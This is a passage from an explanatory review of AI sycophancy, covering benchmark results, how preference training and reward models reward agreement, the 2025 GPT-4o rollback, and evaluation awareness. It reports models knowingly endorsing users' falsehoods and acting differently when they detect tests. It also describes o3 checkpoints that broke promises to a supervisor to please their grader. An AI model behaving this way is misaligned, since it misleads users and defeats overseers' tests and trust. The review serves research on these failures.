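If the implementer's reluctance cut A's chances by a fifth, the average would be 54%, worse than with the like-minded implementer. An organisation therefore gains from some disagreement, but loses if the disagreement reduces effort too much. The example leaves out that disagreement also makes the manager's choice more credible. An implementer who knows that the manager must take this reluctance into account can infer that the evidence favours A if the manager still chooses it.

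This is a weak argument for designing AI systems to prefer different projects than their users do. The manager in the example follows the evidence because the implementer would otherwise put in less effort, and few users would want an AI agent that did poor work on plans it disliked. An AI advisor can object openly and still do the task well.

### Which assumptions fit an AI system

These theories can apply even to an AI system that doesn't want a good reputation, because training can favour the same answers that a self-interested advisor would choose.

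Prendergast's assumptions fit AI assistants best. People who rate AI answers during training often cannot check them, so they rely partly on their own opinions, and users often reveal theirs in the question. His theory also fits the easy cases in which sycophancy is clearest. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models repeated users' false claims about simple sums and facts, even though they answered correctly when asked neutrally. The shop example cannot explain this, because an advisor whose evidence was right 99% of the time would be 96% sure that the principal was wrong, even if the principal was 80% confident. Cheng and Reshidi's theory does not explain it well either, because an assistant should be about as reliable on simple sums as its developer advertises. A reward for matching the user's opinion is a simpler explanation.

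On harder questions, such as whether a business plan is sound, it is more difficult to tell why an advisor agrees. The shop example assumes that the principal's 80% confidence reflects real knowledge, but an owner's confidence in their own plan may reflect little more than enthusiasm. If the advisor ignored that confidence and started from even odds, the unfavourable evidence would make failure 70% likely, and the advisor would say so. An AI system that overestimates how much its users know could therefore look sycophantic while trying to be accurate.

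Theories of reputation fit chatbots less neatly, because the reputation belongs mainly to the developer. A developer might train a chatbot to avoid objections that make it seem preachy, much as Morris's honest advisor avoids seeming biased. Levit and Malenko's two audiences correspond to a business that wants satisfied customers and an auditor who wants errors found, since the two would value different assistants. But the self-reinforcing cycle in Levit and Malenko's theory depends on directors' votes deciding who makes the next appointment, and a chatbot's answers have no comparable effect on who chooses chatbots.

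Proper scoring rules are harder to use on real advice than on questions with known answers, because the advice can determine whether anyone learns the outcome. If someone planning to open a shop is warned that it will fail and never opens it, nobody finds out whether the warning was right, and the forecast gets no score. If unscored forecasts carry no penalty, an advisor can avoid bad scores by warning against everything.

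## How often do AI advisors go along with a user who is wrong?

Recent AI models endorse most false claims if the user argues for long enough. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models against a simulated user who defended false beliefs about matters of fact. The models had endorsed between 25% and 51% of the beliefs within five turns, and between 65% and 97% within 25 turns.

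These rates can't be compared with directors' dissent rates, because in most AI tests the user is always wrong, so every agreement is a missed objection. Such tests measure missed objections well but usually don't measure how often the AI objects when the user is right.

| What the user does | What researchers compare | Are false objections counted? |
|---|---|---|
| States a wrong answer | The model's answers with and without the user's opinion | Usually not |
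| Pushes back on a correct answer | The model's answers before and after the pressure | Not if the user is always wrong |
| Asks for approval of bad conduct | The model's verdict and other people's | Not if all the conduct is bad |
| Applies pressure while a document supplies evidence | The model's answer and the one the evidence supports | Partly |

### A wrong answer in the question

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a remark such as "I believe the answer is X", where X is wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that ran this test on seven model families. On average, the models agreed with the incorrect belief 63.7% of the time. Those models are now old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

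Researchers often drop the questions that a model gets wrong when asked neutrally, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did to rule out ignorance as the cause of wrong answers. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) does this for models that process both images and text, then applies five kinds of pressure. The pressure comes either in the same message as the question or after the model has answered, which tests whether it will abandon an answer it has already given. Dropping these questions also removes every case in which the user could have corrected the model, so a model that never changed its answers in response to users would get a perfect score.

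Batzner and colleagues argue that some common tests measure something other than sycophancy. A model that changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may simply give unstable answers. A model that answers differently when told the user is a doctoral student may be sensibly adapting to what that person knows. None of the studies they reviewed checked whether people found the answers sycophantic.

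### Approval of bad conduct

Many requests for advice have no answer that a researcher can look up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used human judgements instead. They gave 11 models three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 general questions about personal matters, each with a reply from a Reddit user or an advice columnist.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Readers had judged every one of these authors to be in the wrong.
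- 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as pretending to have already sent some documents.

For the general questions and harmful actions, another AI model labelled each reply. The approval rate is the share of replies that approved of the user's action, excluding replies that didn't clearly approve or disapprove.

| Prompts | Models' average approval rate | Human approval rate |
|---|---|---|
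| General advice | 87% | 39% |
| Authors judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| Harmful actions | 47% | No comparison |

The paper's abstract states that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) repeats that wording, but the figure is in percentage points. In the preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list each model's approval rate on general advice. These rates average 87.4%, which is 48 points above the human rate of 39.1% and more than twice as high. A 49% relative increase would have put the models' rate at about 58%. For the Reddit disputes, a relative increase can't be calculated because the human rate is zero. The 49-point figure is probably an average across the sets of prompts, which had differences of 48, 51 and 47 points.

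The human rate is zero because the researchers kept only disputes in which the readers' verdict went against the poster, although some individual readers presumably took the poster's side. The 51-point gap is therefore between the models and a consensus, not between the models and a typical person. Cheng and colleagues report that the result also held when they used the judgements of paid online workers. But because every poster in this set was in the wrong, a model that condemned everybody would have scored perfectly.

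The approval rates also leave out most of the replies. On general advice, between 57% and 86% of a model's replies took no explicit side, and the same was true of 68% of the human replies. The preprint's counts allow a calculation that includes them:

| Replies to general advice questions | Average of 11 models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly approve | 25% | 12% |
| Explicitly disapprove | 3% | 19% |
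| Take no explicit side | 72% | 68% |

On this count, models approved about twice as often as people and objected about one-sixth as often. The difference in objections is the closest equivalent to a director's dissent rate. Part of it may come from the choice of human replies, because most were the highest-voted comments on Reddit, which may be blunter than ordinary advice.

Leaving out replies that take no explicit side can reverse a ranking of models by how often they approve of harmful actions. Among replies that took a side, GPT-5 approved of the action in 57% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 29%. But GPT-5 took no explicit side in 92% of its replies. Across all replies, GPT-5 approved in only 4% and Claude in 8%. GPT-5 also objected less often, in 3% of replies compared with Claude's 19%.

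Which ranking is fairer depends on how users interpret neutral replies. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took them as approval. However, two trained labellers agreed on only 49% of replies when separating implicit approval from neutrality, compared with 84% when separating only clear approval from clear disapproval.

These results describe models that Cheng and colleagues tested between March and August 2025. Developers have since replaced most of them.

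### A user who keeps pushing

Tang and colleagues tested newer models. One AI model plays a user who sincerely holds a false belief and never concedes. In every turn it must make a new argument, using one of 23 kinds of fallacy or plain disagreement. After each reply, another AI model scores how firmly the tested model still holds the correct position. A conversation counts as a collapse only if the tested model asserts the false belief in its own voice, without conditions.

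The test used 100 questions based on a factual mistake and 100 requests for advice based on a stereotype. The table shows the share of conversations in which the AI had given in to the user by each point.

| Model | Facts, 5 turns | Facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
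| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for facts include two to eight questions per model on which the model's first reply did not take the correct position. Removing these questions changes little, and the 25-turn rates still range from 64% to 97%. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because developers explicitly train them not to endorse stereotypes but do not train them in the same way to defend facts against a persistent user.

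In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek correctly explained that they use electromagnetic sensors that detect metal, but it gave in on the twelfth turn. In its written reasoning, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but its reply left the note out. In 83% of the cases where DeepSeek gave in on a factual question, its reasoning still contained the correct fact. The share was 50% for Claude Sonnet 5, counting only the cases where it had produced reasoning. Ignorance therefore cannot explain many of these cases, though the reasoning does not show what caused them.

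Models gave a weaker reply after 44% of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20% for logical fallacies and 22% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when a model was already wavering.

The rates also depend on how the user is simulated. When Tang and colleagues replaced the simulated user with a fixed script from an earlier test, DeepSeek's five-turn rate fell from 50% to 20%. With a weaker model as the user, the 25-turn rate fell from 92% to 75%. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 5 was the simulated user, the judge and one of the models tested, which might have biased its own score. A human who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

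These rates probably overstate how often models give in to ordinary users, because few people argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. But the test is lenient about what counts as a collapse. It did not count one model's advice that a traveller act as if everyone in a country were out to get them, because the model had not stated the stereotype as a general truth.

In an informal test of a newer model, TWiT presenter Mikah Sargent pushed GPT-6 three times on each of two facts, and it kept to the correct answer every time. The facts were easy (one was the capital of Australia) and the conversations short, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would do after 25 turns. TWiT also reported in November 2026 that, according to the University of Cincinnati, AI companies had made substantial changes since a related study by the university's researchers.

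### Medical, business and financial advice

*MedPRESS* (2026) adapts the pushback test to medicine. A simulated patient first describes a situation and an unsafe belief without applying any pressure. In the next four turns, the patient appeals to personal experience, then to friends and family, then to articles or videos, and finally challenges the model directly.

In one case, a patient was taking two products that both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol). GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with published weights, gave safe advice for three turns, so it would have passed a test of only its first answer. It began to agree with the patient once they cited outside material, even though its instructions were meant to prevent sycophancy.

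A medical test of sycophancy must also record whether a change of answer was for the better. Batista and Griffiths cite Fanous and colleagues (2025), who reported sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases across medical and mathematical questions. Models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases, so about three quarters of the sycophantic cases did not involve replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

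Business and financial advice is harder to test, because it may take years to learn whether a plan was sound. An experiment on spending cuts by So and Imas comes close to such a test, but it measured bias toward the chief executive's bonus, not agreement with a mistaken belief.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by reversing the user's position. Batista and Griffiths note that a chatbot is likely to agree whether a user suggests that films are getting longer or shorter. At least one of those answers must be wrong, and the researcher does not need to know which. The same method could work for a choice between two business plans.

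Sargent tested GPT-6 with an invented quarrel between two friends, Alex and Jordan. The model blamed Alex whether the user claimed to be Alex or Jordan. When "Alex" pushed back twice without adding facts about the quarrel, the model still blamed Alex, but "only slightly". A test that recorded only the verdict would have missed this change.

### What developers report about current models

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), which describes how the model was tested, Anthropic reports that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had increased slightly. This second measure resembles a count of false objections. If the model had merely become more negative, sycophancy would have fallen and wet-blanket responses would have risen by similar amounts. The wording suggests that sycophancy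 fell by more than wet-blanket responses rose, but rates would be better evidence than these descriptions.

The same model was much less sycophantic than its predecessor, but it still gave in within 25 turns on 74% of the factual questions in Tang and colleagues' difficult test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on hallucinations, deceiving users and conversations about mental health, but none of its safety and alignment sections has sycophancy in its title. Developers also design their own tests, so scores from different companies' cards would not be directly comparable. Tang and colleagues' figures are more useful for comparing developers, although OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and Anthropic has released larger models than Sonnet 5.

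Any of these scores could mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. For the same card, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. For later models, Anthropic examined internal activity during simulated conversations for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

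These transcripts covered many kinds of behaviour, not only sycophancy. cheema objects that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The measured rate of sycophancy could be too low if a model recognises a test of honesty and holds its position more firmly than it would with a real user. It could be too high if a model treats an exchange with a stubborn simulated user as a game and goes along with the user.

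Using real people's conversations reduces this problem. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues had about 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to take their side or to oppose it. The researchers then had GPT-4o and GPT-5 write the next reply in these conversations. Both models approved of the users' actions about as often as the chatbot instructed to take their side. However, the two models may partly have continued in the tone of the experimental chatbot, which wrote the earlier replies.

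### Tests that count both errors

*FIGS* criticises an earlier test, SYCON Bench, for rewarding stubbornness. In part of that test, the simulated user repeats the same general disagreement five times and never gives a valid reason, so a model that ignores good arguments would score as well as one that yields only to good arguments. *FIGS* separately tests whether a model changes its mind when the user gives a valid reason.

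*Jagged Judges* (2026) distinguishes answer changes that correct an error from those that introduce one. In an invented example, a persuasive user gets a model to change all five of its answers, three for the worse and two for the better. The rate of change is 100%, but the rate of harmful change is 60%.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) measures both errors on the same questions, using a test called CoPE-Bench. The test starts with questions that a model answers correctly when asked neutrally, then adds unsupported pressure from the user, a passage that supports a different answer, or both.

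Suppose a model, on its own, answers that a company was founded in 1998, the user insists on 2003, and the passage gives 2001. The test counts 2003 as sycophancy, 1998 as stubbornness and 2001 as correct. With only two possible answers, a researcher could not tell whether the model had followed the user or the evidence.

The passages contain deliberately false information, so that the model cannot already know the answer they support. The test therefore counts a model as stubborn when it keeps an answer that is true in the real world. That is reasonable if the task is to follow the supplied document, but less so for an advisor, who should sometimes doubt a document. Stubbornness in this test also differs from objecting to a user who is right, because any claim the user makes is wrong.

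### When moving toward the user is reasonable

A user's opinion can be evidence, so an honest advisor should sometimes move toward it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move:

odds after = odds before × (chance the user would say this if it were true / chance the user would say it if it were false)

Suppose a model thinks there is a 30% chance that an expense is tax-deductible, and a user says it is. Users like this one would say so 80% of the time when the expense is deductible and 40% of the time when it is not, so the model's odds should double from 0.43 to 0.86, which is a probability of 46%.

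| The model's new estimate | Reasonable change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +16 points | 16 points too low (stubborn) |
| 46% | +16 points | None |
| 75% | +16 points | 29 points too high (sycophantic) |

This measure catches both errors, and it can show that a model was right to change its answer when a simpler test would count the change against it. If the model had started at 40%, the same remark should have raised its estimate to 57%, changing its yes-or-no answer from "no" to "yes". If the expense was not in fact deductible, a pushback test would have counted that change as sycophancy.

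Atwell and colleagues (2025), cited by Batista and Griffiths, define sycophancy as a departure from rational updating. They found that models moved further toward users' beliefs than rational inference would justify. Rational updating therefore accounts for some of the models' agreement with mistaken users, but not all of it.

A user who repeats a claim without new evidence gives the model almost no further reason to change its answer. The simulated user in Tang and colleagues' test made a new argument each time, but used a fallacy in 86% of turns. The rise in collapses between the fifth and twenty-fifth turns is therefore hard to defend as rational updating.

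The main difficulty is deciding how reliable the user is. A researcher can set the user's reliability in a test, but a chatbot usually has to guess it. The method also needs the model's probabilities, and the probabilities a model states may not match the ones that guide its answers.

Batista and Griffiths apply Bayes' rule to the user instead of the model, and find that a chatbot can mislead a rational person without saying anything false. They gave 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence, which was that all three numbers must be even. Many people in such tasks guess a narrower rule, such as "even numbers that increase by two". If a chatbot then offers 8-10-12, its example is correct but fits both rules.

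Suppose one in 20 of the possible even sequences increases by two, and a person thinks the two rules are equally likely. If the chatbot had picked its example at random, 8-10-12 would be 20 times as likely under the narrow rule, and the person should become 95% sure of that rule. But if the chatbot picked the example to fit the person's guess, the example is no evidence for either rule, and the person should stay at 50%. A person who doesn't know how the chatbot chooses its examples becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

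In the experiment, 29.5% of people who saw random even sequences found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 without instructions about which examples to give. When the researchers told the model to choose examples that confirmed the person's guess, 8.4% found the rule, a rate statistically indistinguishable from 5.9%. Agreement may not be the whole explanation, because only 14.1% found the rule when the model deliberately chose examples that contradicted their guess. Tests that check whether a model endorses a false claim would not detect this kind of failure.

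## How does training reward an AI advisor for agreeing?

If the people who rate an AI system's answers choose one that endorses a user's mistake only somewhat more often than one that corrects it, training can make endorsement the system's usual reply. The evidence on whether raters do this is mixed, and it depends on who they are and what the question is about.

Preference training usually follows earlier stages in which a model learns to predict text and to imitate good answers. It has three steps:

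1. People or AI judges compare answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, so that it gives higher scores to the kinds of answers the raters preferred.
3. The system writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

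### From comparisons to behaviour

Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which links scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring A. The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that the rater prefers A, so a 60% chance corresponds to a difference of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

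In the third step, the software looks for a system that maximises

average score − β × distance from the original model

The distance measures how far the probabilities of the system's answers have moved, and β sets the penalty for moving them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the exact solution, which real training only approximates:

new probability = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

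Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

Suppose a user states something false. The original model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user the other 80%. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.41 / 0.2), which is 1.5 to the fifth power, or 7.6. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.9, so the model now agrees about 65% of the time. It corrects the user only about 35% of the time, even though raters preferred the correction in 40% of comparisons.

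The table shows how often the same model would wrongly agree under other assumptions.

| Raters prefer the agreeing answer | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% of the time | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% of the time | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 60% of the time | 36% | 65% | 94% |

The answer most raters prefer determines whether wrong agreement rises or falls, and β determines by how much. If raters chose the correction 60% of the time, the same training would almost eliminate wrong agreement.

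This kind of training multiplies the probability that a model already gives to a response. In the main example, a model that originally agreed with the false claim 0.1% of the time would agree only 0.8% of the time after training. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect training to amplify agreement very little where a model is already confident of the answer whatever the user says.

The example treats all corrections as equally good. Suppose instead that one correction in ten is so clear that raters choose it over agreement 99% of the time, while they choose the others 40% of the time. Raters would still prefer the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons. But the clear correction scores so far above everything else that strong training would make the model give it almost every time. Similarly, if a few agreeing answers are unusually persuasive, training can lead the model to give mostly those,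 even if agreement scores worse on average.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

The early evidence came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human comparisons collected by Anthropic and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so an answer that endorsed a user's false claim would gain from matching the user's beliefs but lose from being less truthful.

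*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper by researchers at Meta, grades how agreeable each answer was in three sets of comparisons and separates cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong. The last column leaves out pairs whose answers were equally agreeable.

| Data | Raters | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Less agreeable | Share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
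| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Paid workers acting as users | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Two of these shares are close to the 60% in the worked example, but they include claims the user was right about. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena and 3 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. A general human preference for flattery cannot explain such different results.

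Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are more likely to reward agreement when they rate answers to their own questions, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will think the agreeing answer is correct. The large margin in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own messages, fits this conjecture but isn't a test of it, because the three groups also differed in their instructions and in the answers they saw.

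If most users in the data are right, raters will mostly choose answers that agree with the user for good reasons, and a reward model may learn to give agreement itself a high score. The researchers at Meta raise this possibility, but they did not train any models on the human comparisons to check it.

### What reward models favour

Current reward models often give the top score to a user's wrong answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion, then added a suggestion from the user. An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column of figures and 100% in the second.

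| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

DeBERTa has the worst figure, but sycophancy may not be the main reason. It ranked all these correct answers first when the user said nothing, but only 60% of them after the user endorsed them, so any extra remark seems to disturb its scores. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case of sycophancy, because it almost always favoured the user's answer when that answer was right and usually favoured it when it was wrong.

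Fein and colleagues also found that all five models rated confident wrong answers higher than the same answers with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer included one, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. An advisor that objects tentatively, as an honest one often should, may therefore lose points for both the hedge and the disagreement.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward scores would push a system toward sycophancy. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell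 on the others. This supports the theory's main prediction and means the same reward model can make a system more honest on most questions and less honest on a large minority.

An older experiment shows how persuasive writing can mislead both reward models and people. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and compared sycophantic answers with truthful ones. The reward model used to train Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still ranked the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually strong, since each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

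Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and were not the people who supposedly held the false belief, so Sharma and colleagues were testing whether people could recognise the truth, not whether they liked being told they were right. Like the boss in Prendergast's model, raters who can't check an answer may reward a falsehood even if they don't want to be flattered.

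Optimizing for the Claude 2 reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference training cannot be its only source.

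### AI judges can have the same bias

The bias toward agreement can persist when AI judges replace human raters. Meta's researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with instructions that emphasised one of 20 such values or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained toward these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained toward the opposites. The gap had been 1.7 points at step 500 and was still growing. But the researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and with 20 randomly chosen values the effect went in both directions. The experiment shows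 how the bias can arise but gives little indication of how large it is in commercial systems.

Telling the judge to avoid sycophancy may not be enough either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model chose between answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still rewarded sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update

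The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of user ratings apparently making a commercial model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

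A new signal can have this effect without anyone intending it. In an invented example, the earlier model wrongly agrees 20% of the time, and β is again 0.2. The main signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than agreement, while user ratings score agreement 0.6 higher.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Combined advantage of agreeing | Wrong agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
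| 100% | 0% | −0.30 | 5% |
| 80% | 20% | −0.12 | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | +0.15 | 35% |

When user ratings have a weight of 20%, training reduces sycophancy less, but wrong agreement still falls below its original rate of 20%. At a weight of 50%, training increases sycophancy. The main signal is the same in every row.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's account does not separate the effects of those changes from that of the ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually.

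OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy at the time. OpenAI based its decision to release the model partly on a trial with a small group of users, and the trial's measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because a model that had learned to win those ratings would be expected to do well.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help if people eventually notice bad advice, but it would help less with someone who closes a failing shop two years after a chatbot's praise and never connects the two.

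### When a system treats honesty as the opposite of agreement

Sycophancy could persist even where raters approve of honesty more often than agreement. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that learns what raters like. The system assumes that if raters approve of agreement with probability θ, they must approve of honest correction with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent raters who like both.

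Let p_S be the true chance that raters approve of a sycophantic answer, p_H the true chance that they approve of an honest one, and s the share of answers in which the system is sycophantic. The value of θ that best fits its experience is

θ = s × p_S + (1 − s) × (1 − p_H)

The system then agrees if θ is above 0.5 and is honest if θ is below 0.5.

Suppose raters approve of 60% of sycophantic answers and 80% of honest ones. A system that always agrees estimates θ, the chance that agreement wins approval, at 0.6. It infers that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, so it continues to agree. A system that is always honest estimates θ at 0.2 and stays honest. A system that starts out agreeing more than 75% of the time (s > 0.75) gets stuck agreeing, even though honesty would earn it more approval.

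| What raters approve of more than half the time | Long-run behaviour in the model |
|---|---|
| Only honest answers | Honest |
| Only sycophantic answers | Sycophantic |
| Both | Either, depending on where it starts |
| Neither | Switches back and forth |

If the system had an accurate picture of the raters, it would be honest whenever they approved of honest answers more often than sycophantic ones. With the simplified picture, honesty is the only stable outcome if raters approve of honest answers more than half the time and of sycophantic answers less than half the time. Xu and colleagues report that experiments with six model families showed the pattern the theory predicts.

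The theory applies better to thumbs-up ratings than to comparisons. Users who rate one answer at a time can like both sycophantic and honest answers, as in the example. If raters always choose between the two, approving of one means rejecting the other, so p_S and p_H add up to 1, the system's simple picture is correct, and the trap disappears. It is also unclear how well the theory describes ordinary preference training, in which the software adjusts probabilities directly and the system need not form any view of its raters.

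### What corresponds to reappointment?

The closest counterpart to a director's reappointment is the repeated decision, during training, about which kinds of answers to make more likely. In the method that the Meta researchers used, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the software compares each answer's score with the group's average. It makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Training therefore makes agreement more likely if answers that agree tend to beat the average, even if the model has no information about being scored.

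A director, by contrast, can think ahead to the next term. An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI suggests that some AI systems can come to do something similar.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They wanted to know whether a model was acting on its beliefs about what the grader, whatever scores its answers, would reward. Ordinary behaviour can't show this, because a model trying to do a task well and one trying to get a high score act alike whenever the grader rewards good work.

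The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

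| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader in both cases, against the stated wishes of its developer's leadership. It had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents. Later versions were also more likely to side with the grader against users or developers on harmless matters of coding style. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the models' preferences changed much less during training.

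A model that tries to please its grader rather than its users would become sycophantic or contradict users freely, depending on whether it believed that the grader rewarded agreement or corrections.

These were unreleased versions of an older model, and the result may not hold for other systems. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and did not find the effect.

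### Why grader-pleasing might spread

The difference between o3 and Olmo could reflect the amount or variety of their training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as working out what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

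A rough calculation shows why training on varied tasks can favour a general habit of pleasing the grader over habits suited to one kind of task. Suppose training has 10,000 steps, and a habit's odds rise by 0.1% each time it is rewarded. If every step uses the same kind of task, the general habit and the habit suited to that task are both rewarded every time. The odds of each rise about 22,000-fold, so whichever was rarer at the start stays rarer. If the steps are divided equally among 100 kinds of task, each specialised habit is rewarded in only 100 steps, and its odds rise by about 11%. The odds of the general habit still rise about 22,000-fold.

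Agreeing with the user might spread for the same reason, since it can win approval on almost any subject, while knowing how traffic lights work helps with very few questions. This extends the theory, and none of these studies tests it.

### Where the comparison with directors fails

Training selects for agreement far more strongly than boards do. Jiang and colleagues found reappointment rates of 55.6% for quiet directors and 44.6% for dissenters. At those rates, each round of reappointment would multiply the odds that a director is quiet by about 1.25, if nothing else changed the mix. Matching the 7.6-fold increase in the worked example would take about nine rounds, or 27 years of three-year terms.

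Habits acquired in training can also outlast the reward that produced them. Second-term directors dissent more because they have no reappointment to lose, but a model that agrees out of habit will go on agreeing after training ends, when no score is at stake, until someone retrains it. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader is more like a director, because its behaviour can change as soon as those beliefs do. For example, the late version of o3 broke its promise either 87% or 9% of the time, depending on which documents it had read.

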